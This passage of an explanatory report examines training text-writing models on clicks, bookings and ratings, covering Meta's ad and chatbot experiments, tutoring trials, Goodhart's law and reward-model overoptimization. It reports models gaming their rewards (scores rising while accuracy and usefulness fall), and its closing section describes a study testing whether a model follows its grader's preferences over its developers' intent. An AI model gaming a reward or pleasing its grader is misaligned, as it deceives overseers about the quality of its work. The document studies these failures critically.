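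*StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to what a school would need. It trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. It also scores whether the simulated student reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance, because training would reward a tutor for that result. *StudentSim* leaves it to controlled studies with real students to test whether the real learner would also have reached that answer.

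Most of the known errors make simulated students seem more capable and attentive than real ones. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found their language too sophisticated and their emotions flat. It also warns that a simulated student with severe attention problems may become steadily more focused and cooperative during a conversation, because developers have trained the underlying model to respond that way. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models rate highly detailed feedback full of symbols more favourably than real learners do. Because simulated students don't get bored, a reward built on their responses would probably favour long, dense algebra worksheets.

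### Predicting reactions to health messages

Researchers have deliberately collected people's reactions to health campaigns. Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025), in *PHORECAST*, surveyed 1,095 American adults about 37 public health posters on subjects including vaccination, smoking and mental health. Each participant described their background and personality, then looked at five posters. For each poster, they rated eight emotions, such as fear and hope, and four other reactions, such as concern and motivation to change, from 1 to 9. They also wrote down whatever came to mind. The survey didn't record whether anyone later got vaccinated or stopped smoking.

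The researchers used these answers to train two models that can read images and text. Meta's Llama predicted the exact rating 17% of the time before training, about as often as a random baseline, and 40% of the time afterwards. Google's Gemma rose from 24% to 40%. On a looser test, which accepted any prediction within two points, Gemma improved only from 78% to 80%, and the random baseline scored 66%. On the nine-point scale, two points can separate a resident who is mildly worried from one who is very worried.

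Accuracy also varied between groups. In a separate analysis with the looser test, Llama's overall accuracy rose from 52% to 70%, but it fell for Hindus, agnostics and non-binary people, groups that each supplied few ratings. Only 12 of the 7,879 ratings in the analysis came from people aged 65 or over. Each participant gave 12 ratings per poster, so these could all be one person's reactions to one poster. Llama came within two points on eight of them before training and seven after. A flu campaign would therefore have almost no evidence about older residents, who are the most likely to be hospitalized.

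Another project tried to generate the survey respondents themselves. In *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) used answers from American adults who took repeated flu surveys between 2016 and 2020. The synthetic respondents gave roughly the right mix of answers to individual questions, but reproduced the relationships between a person's answers less accurately. Suppose the right share of synthetic residents fear side effects and the right share refuse the vaccine, but the two groups overlap less than they do among real residents. A county that used them to test a message about side effects could badly misjudge how many refusals the message would prevent.

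### People who leave no record

Some of the people a text is meant for never appear in the records. Suppose the county sends two messages, each to a random group of 12,000 residents, and 3,000 people in each group have phones that can't open a booking page. One message contains only a link to the page. The other also includes the clinic's phone number, which makes it longer, and slightly fewer people get as far as the link.

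| Bookings per 12,000 residents | Link only | Link and phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Online, which the county records | 360 | 315 |
| By phone, which it doesn't | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 360 | 405 |

The message with the phone number produces 45 more bookings than the other message, but the records show 45 fewer. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because the two groups of residents are already alike and the error comes from the county not counting some of what they did.

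Schools can make the same mistake by discarding unfinished work. If ten of 30 students give up on a worksheet and the other 20 average 80%, that worksheet will look better than one that all 30 finish with an average of 70%. The reward then favours worksheets that drive weaker students away.

When the records include too few people from a group, the county can give each of their responses more weight. If residents over 75 make up 2% of the records but 10% of the people the county wants to reach, it can count each of their responses five times. This also multiplies the noise in those responses, and it assumes that older residents who click links are similar to those who don't. Weighting can't recover the 90 phone bookings, and more online data would only make the reward model more certain to score the wrong message higher, so a writing model trained on its scores would learn to leave out the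 phone number.

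## Training the model, and the gains measured in use

A reward model can only rank messages, so to get better ones, a team has to use its scores to change the model that writes them. Meta's advertising system is the best-documented case of a company doing this with audience behaviour and then testing the result on the public.

### How Meta trained its ad writer

Before Meta offered any AI writing tool, advertisers on Facebook could enter several versions of the text for one ad, and Meta's system would find which drew the most clicks. The picture, title and intended audience stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues collected English versions with at least 2,000 views each, formed about 7 million pairs, and marked the version with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. They then trained a pairwise reward model on these pairs. The pairs allow a much fairer comparison than ordinary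 records, but Meta's system also decided who saw which version, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. Jung and An reached 86.5% with headlines, but they had kept only pairs with a clear winner. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets only about 60 clicks, so many of Meta's winners may have won by chance. An inaccurate reward model can still be useful over thousands of adjustments because its random errors tend to cancel out, but training reinforces its consistent errors.

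The writing model started as Meta's imitation model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. During training it received ad texts that people had written, produced new versions, and had each version scored by the reward model. An algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then made high-scoring versions more likely. It didn't aim for the reward alone, but for the highest average of this quantity:

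Score = *r* − *β* × drift − *α* × length

- *r* is the reward model's score for the new text, given the advertiser's original.
- *Drift* measures how much likelier the text has become since training began. It is the natural logarithm of the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one. A drift of 1 means the text is 2.7 times as likely as before, and a drift of 6 means about 400 times. The average drift over everything the new model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives this term its usual name, the KL penalty.
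- *Length* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- *β* and *α* are weights that the developers choose.

The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to its original writing, which was already fluent and resembles the text the reward model was trained to score. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

Suppose the county's model can write either a flashy flu message or a plain one. The flashy message has a higher reward, but it is longer and much less like anything the original model would have written. The weight on length is 0.01.

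| | Flashy message | Plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Drift | 6 | 1 |
| Length | 40 | 20 |
| Score with a drift weight of 0.1 | 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Score with a drift weight of 0.2 | 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

With the lower weight, training favours the flashy message. Doubling the weight reverses the order, and the change comes at 0.12. So a setting that no resident or health official is likely to hear about can decide which style of message the county sends. Neither penalty depends on whether a message is true, so a short, ordinary sentence that is false would incur almost no penalty.

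Even with the penalties, Meta's model began to produce irrelevant or repetitive text after enough training, while its reward kept rising. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgements to choose an earlier saved version.

### The Facebook field test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either the new model, AdLlama, or the imitation model it was built on. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1% (*p* = 0.03).

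It is clearer that AdLlama raised the click rate than by how much. Based on the reported margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The 6.7% estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate, budget and industry. When Jiang and colleagues divided all clicks by all views without these adjustments, they got 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, which is 13% higher.

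Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the experiment measured the gain from training on clicks over imitation alone, not the gain over writing without AI. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed the same. The researchers take this to mean that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The extra variations may also explain part of the rise in clicks, because Meta's system favours the versions that do best and had more to choose from.

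Jiang and colleagues didn't report whether the extra clicks led to purchases, whether the new texts were accurate, or what readers thought afterwards. A shop can tolerate training on clicks instead of purchases, which are rarer, because the owner will notice if visitors stop buying. A health department that trained on clicks would have to check separately whether people were getting vaccinated.

In Meta's test, advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so someone who knew whether a shop was really having a sale could read every sentence. The measured gain therefore came from the model and the advertiser together. A county that let its model text residents directly would lose this human check.

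Nikulkov (2025) presented the method again in *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, a talk for software engineers in San Francisco, but the abstract gives no new figures. Meta's later published results come from chatbots. Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant partly to earn heart reactions. They tried two weights on the heart reward and compared both versions with a version without this training, using at least a million user messages for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. At the assistant's usual rate, the larger increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The model's average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

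### Training on sales instead of clicks

The Chinese search company Baidu has trained a language model to write ads using a measure closer to what advertisers want. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the share of views that lead to a click and then to a conversion, meaning a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Because conversions are rare, they trained a reward model to predict clicks and conversions together, so that the more plentiful click data helped it learn to predict conversions.

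For each search, the writing model produced five texts, and the algorithm rewarded each according to how far its score was above or below the average of the five. On Baidu's live platform, the resulting model raised the conversion rate by 9.19% over an older system. A model trained only to imitate selected ads, including ones with many clicks, raised it by 5.25%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 4% on top of imitation, which is useful but less than half of the total gain.

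Wang and colleagues also trained versions with fewer parts to the reward, adding one part at a time, and compared them after 150 training steps.

| What the reward included | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
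| Accuracy, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same, with some penalties tied to particular words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the texts became more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. Once the reward also covered those qualities, more than three-quarters of the predicted gain disappeared. Some of that drop may only reflect slower progress, because a model improving in several ways at once gets less far in 150 steps. Even so, the other safeguards were still needed when the response metric was closer to the goal. This suggests that the county would still need a separate reward for accuracy if it trained on bookings instead of clicks.

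### Copying the winners

Few schools or counties could run training like Meta's, but there are simpler ways to use the same records. A team can use supervised fine-tuning to make a model imitate its most successful texts, as Baidu did before it turned to reinforcement learning. The model never sees the texts that failed, however, so it can't learn which features set the successful ones apart, and it copies their incidental features along with the ones that made them succeed.

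Some teams combine imitation with a reward model. The writing model produces several attempts, the reward model picks the best, and the writing model then learns to imitate that one. Han and colleagues used the best of four attempts. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's AI characters, used the technique to prepare examples for each new version of their model before turning to reinforcement learning. A team can also leave all the writing to people and use a model only to select from it, as University of Pennsylvania researchers did when they trained a classifier to choose HIV prevention posts.

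### Letting a bandit choose

A *bandit algorithm* leaves the language model unchanged and learns which of a fixed set of options to use. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. The county faces the same choice with its messages, and so does a school deciding which set of instructions to give an AI tutor.

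*Thompson sampling* is a common way to choose which message to send. Suppose the county has sent two flu messages to 1,000 residents each, and message A got 30 bookings while message B got 24. For each message, the computer keeps a range of plausible booking rates, centred on 3% for A and 2.4% for B. Before sending each new text, it draws one rate at random from each range and sends the message with the higher draw. B would have the higher draw about one time in five, so about one resident in five would get it. If the booking rates stayed the same until each message had gone to 10,000 residents, B would have the higher draw less than one time in 200. The county therefore sends B less often as the evidence for A grows.

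*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) combines this with a language model that writes the candidates. In its simulations with 30 candidates, Thompson sampling earned more per view than the best human-written text as the number of views grew, but a test that showed every candidate equally often did not. Thompson sampling was no better at identifying the best text in the end, but fewer people saw the bad ones along the way. This matters for a flu campaign, because residents who get a poor message in October may not get another chance to be persuaded.

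People can read every option before a bandit uses it, which makes this method easier to supervise than reinforcement learning. This advantage shrinks if the language model keeps supplying new options. The system in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization* includes a prompt with critiques drawn from past results and an instruction to beat the current best text. The model's weights never change, but the texts can still move step by step toward whatever raises the metric.

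### A tutoring company's test in the Netherlands

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tested a bandit algorithm with Dutch high-school students who used an AI tutor from the company Futurewhiz. A small neural network used the subject and topic to select one of 20 sets of instructions for the tutor to follow throughout the conversation. "Coach" told the tutor to be warm and go step by step, while "Feynman" told it to have the student explain the subject.

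Many students never did an exercise after talking to the tutor, so there were too few exercise results to use as the reward. Instead, another language model, GPT-5 mini, checked each conversation against 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the student answered mostly correctly and whether the tutor adjusted its help. The researchers weighted each criterion by how closely it matched experts' ratings of 138 conversations. Curiosity received a negative weight, so a student who asked a "why" or "how" question beyond what the task required would lower the tutor's reward. This is a strange incentive for a school product, and although it reflects a correlation in a small sample, the system would still have learned from it.

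With simulated students, the adaptive system outscored two fixed sets of instructions, averaging 0.694 on the weighted score against 0.64 and 0.647 (*p* < 0.001). In March and April 2026, Chang and colleagues tested it with 359 real students in 656 conversations, randomly assigning each student to the adaptive system or the company's usual instructions. The scores were almost identical, at 0.565 and 0.569.

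They also counted how often students went on to do exercises, which happened after 19.6% of conversations with the usual instructions and 19.1% of those where the adaptive system used its highest-rated option. In about a fifth of its conversations, the system instead picked at random, giving better-rated options a higher chance, and students went on to exercises after 28.1% of these. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and it amounts to roughly five students, since the randomising version probably handled only about 60 conversations. The two adaptive versions together reached 20.8% (*p* = 0.76).

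Going on to an exercise is also a form of engagement and doesn't show that a student has learned anything. Students who did exercises after the randomising version got 64.3% of them right, compared with 71.4% after the usual instructions and 75.3% after the version that always used its favourite. These differences could also be due to chance, but a school that chose the version with the highest share of students going on to an exercise would pick the one with the lowest share of correct answers.

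Before the live test, the simulation had also led the system to favor the wrong teaching style, Feynman. After daily updates with data from real students, the system shifted to Coach, whose conversations scored higher (0.622 against 0.558, *p* = 0.03). Real students apparently needed more help than the simulated ones.

### Messages about exercise

A second small trial separated the choice of message type from the writing of the message. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) sent people daily messages encouraging them to walk more. Each message took one of four approaches: tracking one's own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the drawbacks of inactivity, or comparing oneself with others. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of five ways of producing the message. Of the 93 people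 who enrolled, 54 took part actively. They rated 941 messages from 1 to 5 for how appropriate, relatable or useful the messages were.

| How the study produced the message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random type, fixed wording | 2.62 |
| Bandit chose the type, fixed wording | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo chose the type and wrote the message | 3.79 |
| The same, with the person's last ten days of messages and ratings | 3.89 |
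| Bandit chose the type, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the message | 3.79 |

The bandit alone did little better than chance, and the small difference disappeared once Song and colleagues adjusted for the type of message and the participant's state that day. The bandit had few ratings to learn from and could choose among only four approaches. Letting a language model write the message raised ratings by about a point, but these messages were also much longer than the fixed ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated the longer messages higher because they looked more personal.

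The bandit's reward was the rating, so the study can't show whether anyone walked further. Participants rated messages about the benefits of exercise highest (3.74) and those about the costs of inactivity lowest (2.93), but an unwelcome warning might still get someone to exercise. Only 28 people completed matching surveys of their motivation before and after the month. They reported feeling less guilty about not exercising and agreed somewhat more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions, and the final survey fell in an exam period. If the county trained its flu model on residents' ratings, it might likewise produce messages that people enjoy but don't act on.

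### Training once or continuously

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on old data. The model wrote new ads during training, but Facebook users saw none of its ads until training was finished. The reward model scored the training ads based on the results of earlier ads written by people. In continuous training, the team releases a model, records how people respond to its text, updates the reward model, then trains and releases the next version. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a next step because a model could then adapt to new trends and try kinds of text that nobody had written before.

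Nie and colleagues had already worked this way with Meta's AI characters. They built 15 versions and released eight between August 2024 and April 2025, after the public launch. In week-long randomised tests against the version then in use, seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest improvements were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much each active user did. Trained annotators still supplied most of the reward, so these gains don't measure what training on user behaviour alone would achieve.

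Fresh data helped partly because reward models go out of date. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of their choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. A model retrained with the October batch matched 72.1% of the October choices. Fresh conversations also helped the writing model. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy produced 10.6% more activity per active user than the second.

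With the twelfth version, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Yet the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, well above the usual range. Training had raised the writing model's scores in ways that users didn't care for. Nie and colleagues now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. They could catch the mistake quickly because they get their response metric within days, while a county that counts vaccinations might not discover a similar failure until the end of the flu season. Continuous training therefore pushes a team to rely on its fastest signals, such as clicks and practice scores.

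Repeated rounds can also weaken the KL penalty. Nie and colleagues measured drift from a running average of the starting model and later saved versions, so the reference point moved during training. Suppose the county measured drift from the previous winter's model each year. A flashy message could become 2.7 times as likely every winter, with a drift of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 each time. After six winters it would be about 400 times as likely as at the start, which is the same total drift as in the worked example.

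Live feedback corrects some mistakes that old data can't. If the reward model wrongly predicts that residents will like a joke about sneezing, one mailing will show that they don't. But live feedback also reinforces any message that gets a response. Suppose one message in a thousand implies that the clinic has reserved a dose for the resident, and people rush to book. In a single round of training on old data, that message would score well only if the reward model happened to predict its effect. In continuous training, the next reward model learns from those bookings, and the next version of the writing model produces more such messages.

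## When the metric rises and the content gets worse

Meta's ad model and the twelfth version of its AI characters both scored better on their reward models while getting worse by other measures. Goodhart's law predicts that a metric and a goal will diverge like this, but it doesn't explain why, how much training that takes, or whether the result will be a smaller gain than expected or a loss.

### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

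Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from luck. If a metric equals the goal plus some error, the text with the highest score tends to have an error in its favor. Suppose the county tries 20 flu messages and keeps the one with the most bookings. The winner is probably a good message, but it probably also got lucky, so it will tend to get fewer bookings next time. This happens with every imperfect metric. By itself it makes results disappointing but not harmful, because the winner is still better on average than a message picked at random.

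*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when training produces texts outside the range where people have seen the metric and the goal move together. Teachers' algebra worksheets might have up to three hints per problem, and those with more hints might lead to higher practice scores and better exam results. A model trained on practice scores could then write ten hints per problem, with the last one giving away the answer. Practice scores would keep rising even though students no longer worked anything out.

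*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a metric breaks its relationship to the goal. Students who finish more worksheets may do better on the exam only because keen students do both. If the model then makes worksheets quicker to finish, completion goes up but students learn no more algebra. The surrogate paradox, in which improving a stand-in measure makes the real outcome worse, can arise in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example is a teacher who changes students' grades.

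*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Suppose practice scores count toward grades, and the worksheet program gives easier problems to students who start badly. Some students will get the first few wrong on purpose. Score inflation in schools often has a similar cause, since teachers and principals respond to how officials judge them.

Larger samples would reduce the role of chance in the county's comparison of 20 messages, but they wouldn't stop students from failing on purpose. A team therefore needs to know which problem it has.

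### Choosing the highest-scoring draft

A small example shows how the same metric can first help and then harm. A model writes several drafts of a flu message, and the county sends the one with the highest metric. For 99% of drafts:

Metric = goal + error

Here the goal is how much good the message would do. The goal and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of values between −1 and +1. The other 1% of drafts are tricks, such as a message that looks like a missed-delivery notice. Many people click on it and then stop trusting texts from the county. Each trick has a metric of +10 and a goal of −2.

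Ordinary drafts almost never reach a metric of 10, so the county sends a trick whenever the model has written one. If there are no tricks, half of the winner's metric is real and half is luck, because the goal and the error vary equally. The best of ten ordinary drafts has an average metric of about 2.2 and an average goal of 1.1. The chance that none of the ten is a trick is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so:

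Expected goal with ten drafts = 0.904 × 1.1 + 0.096 × (−2) ≈ 0.8

| Drafts to choose from | Chance of at least one trick | Average goal if there are no tricks | Expected metric | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.1 | About 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.3 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

The expected value of the goal peaks at about a dozen drafts. With about 60 drafts, choosing by the metric would serve the county no better than picking one at random. With more, it would do worse than random, even though the metric keeps rising.

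Checking the metric beforehand might not reveal the problem. The metric and the goal have a correlation of about 0.45 across all drafts, which many schools and health departments would consider respectable. If staff examined 50 drafts by hand, they would have a 60% chance of finding no tricks, in which case the correlation in their sample would be around 0.7.

### When more optimisation stays harmless

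*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting more strictly by a metric depends largely on how often the metric's error is extremely large. Normally distributed errors have a "light tail", meaning extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter. The correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring options then fades very slowly, and stricter selection keeps improving the goal. Other errors have a "heavy tail", like the distribution of wealth, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy enough tail, stricter selection first improves the goal and then loses all of the improvement.

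For heavy-tailed errors, they give a rough guide to how strict selection can be. If the metric's correlation with the goal is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Measures in education and health seldom come close to that. He-Yueya and colleagues' worksheet scores, for instance, correlated with teachers' preferences at only 0.66.

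*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes of selecting more and more strictly on the metric.

| Outcome | What happens under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation between metric and goal fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
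| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. They find that the outcome is still benign if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. But they also construct a case where the outcome is strong because the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal. The county's ordinary drafts are a benign case. Adding the tricks means it is no longer benign, because they combine a very large error, +12, with a low value of the goal.

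*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a metric still ranks texts correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount, however large. The danger comes from errors that favour bad texts over good ones.

Such errors may appear only after people start using a system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift toward whatever an algorithm recommends, and a designer who underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's metric correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the metric gave the user a satisfaction score of 986, while the most satisfying algorithm gave 56,539. They don't offer this as evidence about real platforms, but the county would make a similar assumption if it expected residents to react to their fiftieth urgent text as they had to their first.

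### When a drift penalty fails

A penalty on drift is supposed to prevent such failures by keeping the model close to its original writing. In the county's example, a model that wrote only tricks would make each trick 100 times as likely as before, which is a drift of 4.6. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.46, which would barely matter against a trick's metric of 10.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that loosening the penalty lets the model achieve as much of the goal as desired if the reward's error has a light tail. If the error has a heavy tail, however, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model.

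Suppose the original model writes a bizarre text once in a million messages, and the reward model gives it a score of a million. Training then raises its frequency to once in a thousand messages. The average reward rises by about 1,000, but the average drift is only 0.006 because the other 999 messages are unchanged. No reasonable penalty on average drift would prevent this, and residents would be no better off.

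The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. They warn that other sources of reward may not, since heavy tails are common in real life. Likes and shares could plausibly have heavy-tailed errors, because a few posts get far more of them than the rest.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

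They tested reinforcement learning and also "best-of-*n*", which means picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers, as the county did with its drafts. For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fitted the results:

Gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the average drift, *α* measures the early benefit and *β* the later damage. Picking the best of 10 answers amounts to a drift of 1.4, and the best of 1,000 to 5.9. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, with the same rise and fall.

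Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Adding a drift penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model drifted but didn't improve the gold score for the same drift. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

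A later paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, show a similar decline. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the last.

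Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the amount of drift the data can safely support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many therefore adds about 2.3 to the safe drift, whether a team starts with a thousand or a million. The achievable improvement grows even more slowly, with the square root of that logarithm. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about 12%, if all of them were relevant to the task. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws using noisy information, which is how the county chose its message before any tricks appeared.

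Quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward went up. The average drift at step 45 was less than 0.01, so a typical limit on drift would not have stopped the training. Of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

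The rules about safe drift all concern the gap between a reward model and the judgments it learned from. A county also faces a second gap, between those judgments and the goal. If its reward model learns from clicks, more data will help it predict clicks but won't show that residents clicked because they thought they had missed a parcel. Gao and colleagues mention this second gap as the main limitation of their experiment, in which the gold model's choices were correct by definition.

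### A tutor trained to adapt its teaching

The clearest example from education is an October 2026 experiment. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) tested whether training an AI tutor on a measure of good teaching would make it teach better.

Their metric measured how well the tutor adapted lessons to the learner. The tutor read a short description of an imaginary student and planned five activities. For each activity, it made five decisions: how complex the content should be, what kind of thinking to ask for, how much support to give, how the student should take part, and how to approach the subject. Each decision had four options. The researchers scored every option from −1 to +1 using tables based on established theories of learning, which considered factors such as what the student already knew. The metric was the average score of the tutor's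 25 choices.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 imaginary students, and its average score was +0.29. They chose the 30 lowest-scoring plans to improve and the 8 highest-scoring plans for comparison. They then worked out the highest-scoring options for 589 students, including the 30 with the lowest-scoring plans, and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate those options.

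Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the plans from 1 to 5, without knowing the scores or which plans had changed. Several weeks later, they rated plans for the same students, this time with the trained model's plans in place of the 30 weak ones.

| | Metric before | Metric after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 plans with the lowest scores, replaced | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
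| 8 plans with the highest scores, unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

For each kind of decision, the trained model chose the same option in all five activities. It did this for every student, including 200 who weren't in its training data. Educators complained of monotony in about a fifth of their comments on the weakest part of the new plans, but hardly ever in their comments on the original plans. Raters who mentioned monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who didn't.

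The repetition follows from the way the metric averages separate scores. Suppose the tables give these scores for supporting a beginner: 0.6 for step-by-step direction, 0.5 for some help, 0.1 for light coaching and −0.3 for working alone. A good teacher might start with two directed activities and then gradually withdraw the help. The two plans would score:

Gradually less help = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.3

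Step-by-step direction every time = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.6

Replacing any activity with the highest-scoring one never lowers the average, so the highest-scoring plan is one activity repeated five times. More accurate tables might change which activity that is, but the plan would still repeat it. A school that scored worksheets one at a time would have the same problem, because the highest-scoring sequence would repeat a single worksheet.

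The metric also scores plans as if the student learned nothing between the first activity and the fifth. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz therefore rescored the plans for a student who makes progress. Repetition was then rarely the best plan, and the new plans' advantage over the originals that educators preferred shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. Under two other assumptions about how fast the student progresses, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.15. The revised metric still scored each activity separately, so it did not measure how one activity builds on another.

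The trained model also failed to adapt to different students, which the average did not show. For the kind of thinking a task required, it chose repeated practice for all 200 new students. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, about what random choices would earn, but gains on the other four decisions raised the overall score. In a further test, the researchers corrected one kind of decision at a time, left the rest of each plan varied, and achieved at most about a third of the gain in the metric.

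The experiment has several weaknesses. Monotony may not explain the whole fall in ratings, because the explanations that came with each choice also got worse. The trained model copied nearly all of them word for word from 100 stock phrases in its training data, so the explanations no longer referred to the particular student. The raters were graduate students, not practising teachers, and no pupils used the plans. Nobody rated the plans Qwen wrote before its training, although they had scored about the same as Gemini's on the metric and were equally varied.

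The model also learned the repetition from examples, because the researchers calculated the best-scoring plans and trained it to copy them. Reinforcement learning would have pushed the model toward the same plans, though it might have taken longer or stopped short of them.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can be a valid measure of existing teaching and still be harmful as a training target. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. Even before training, educators' ratings had no detectable relationship with the metric, and the lowest-scoring plans were rated as highly as the highest-scoring ones. The metric may never have measured what educators value, or the ratings may have been too similar to reveal a relationship, since 90% were a 4 or a 5.

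### Learning to please the grader

Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to game the reward deliberately, because in 2022 the models weren't capable enough, but they warned that this could change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newer model had begun to act on what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training, would reward.

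A model that follows its grader's preferences and one that does what its developers intended will behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in the code the two copies then wrote would show whose preference the model followed.

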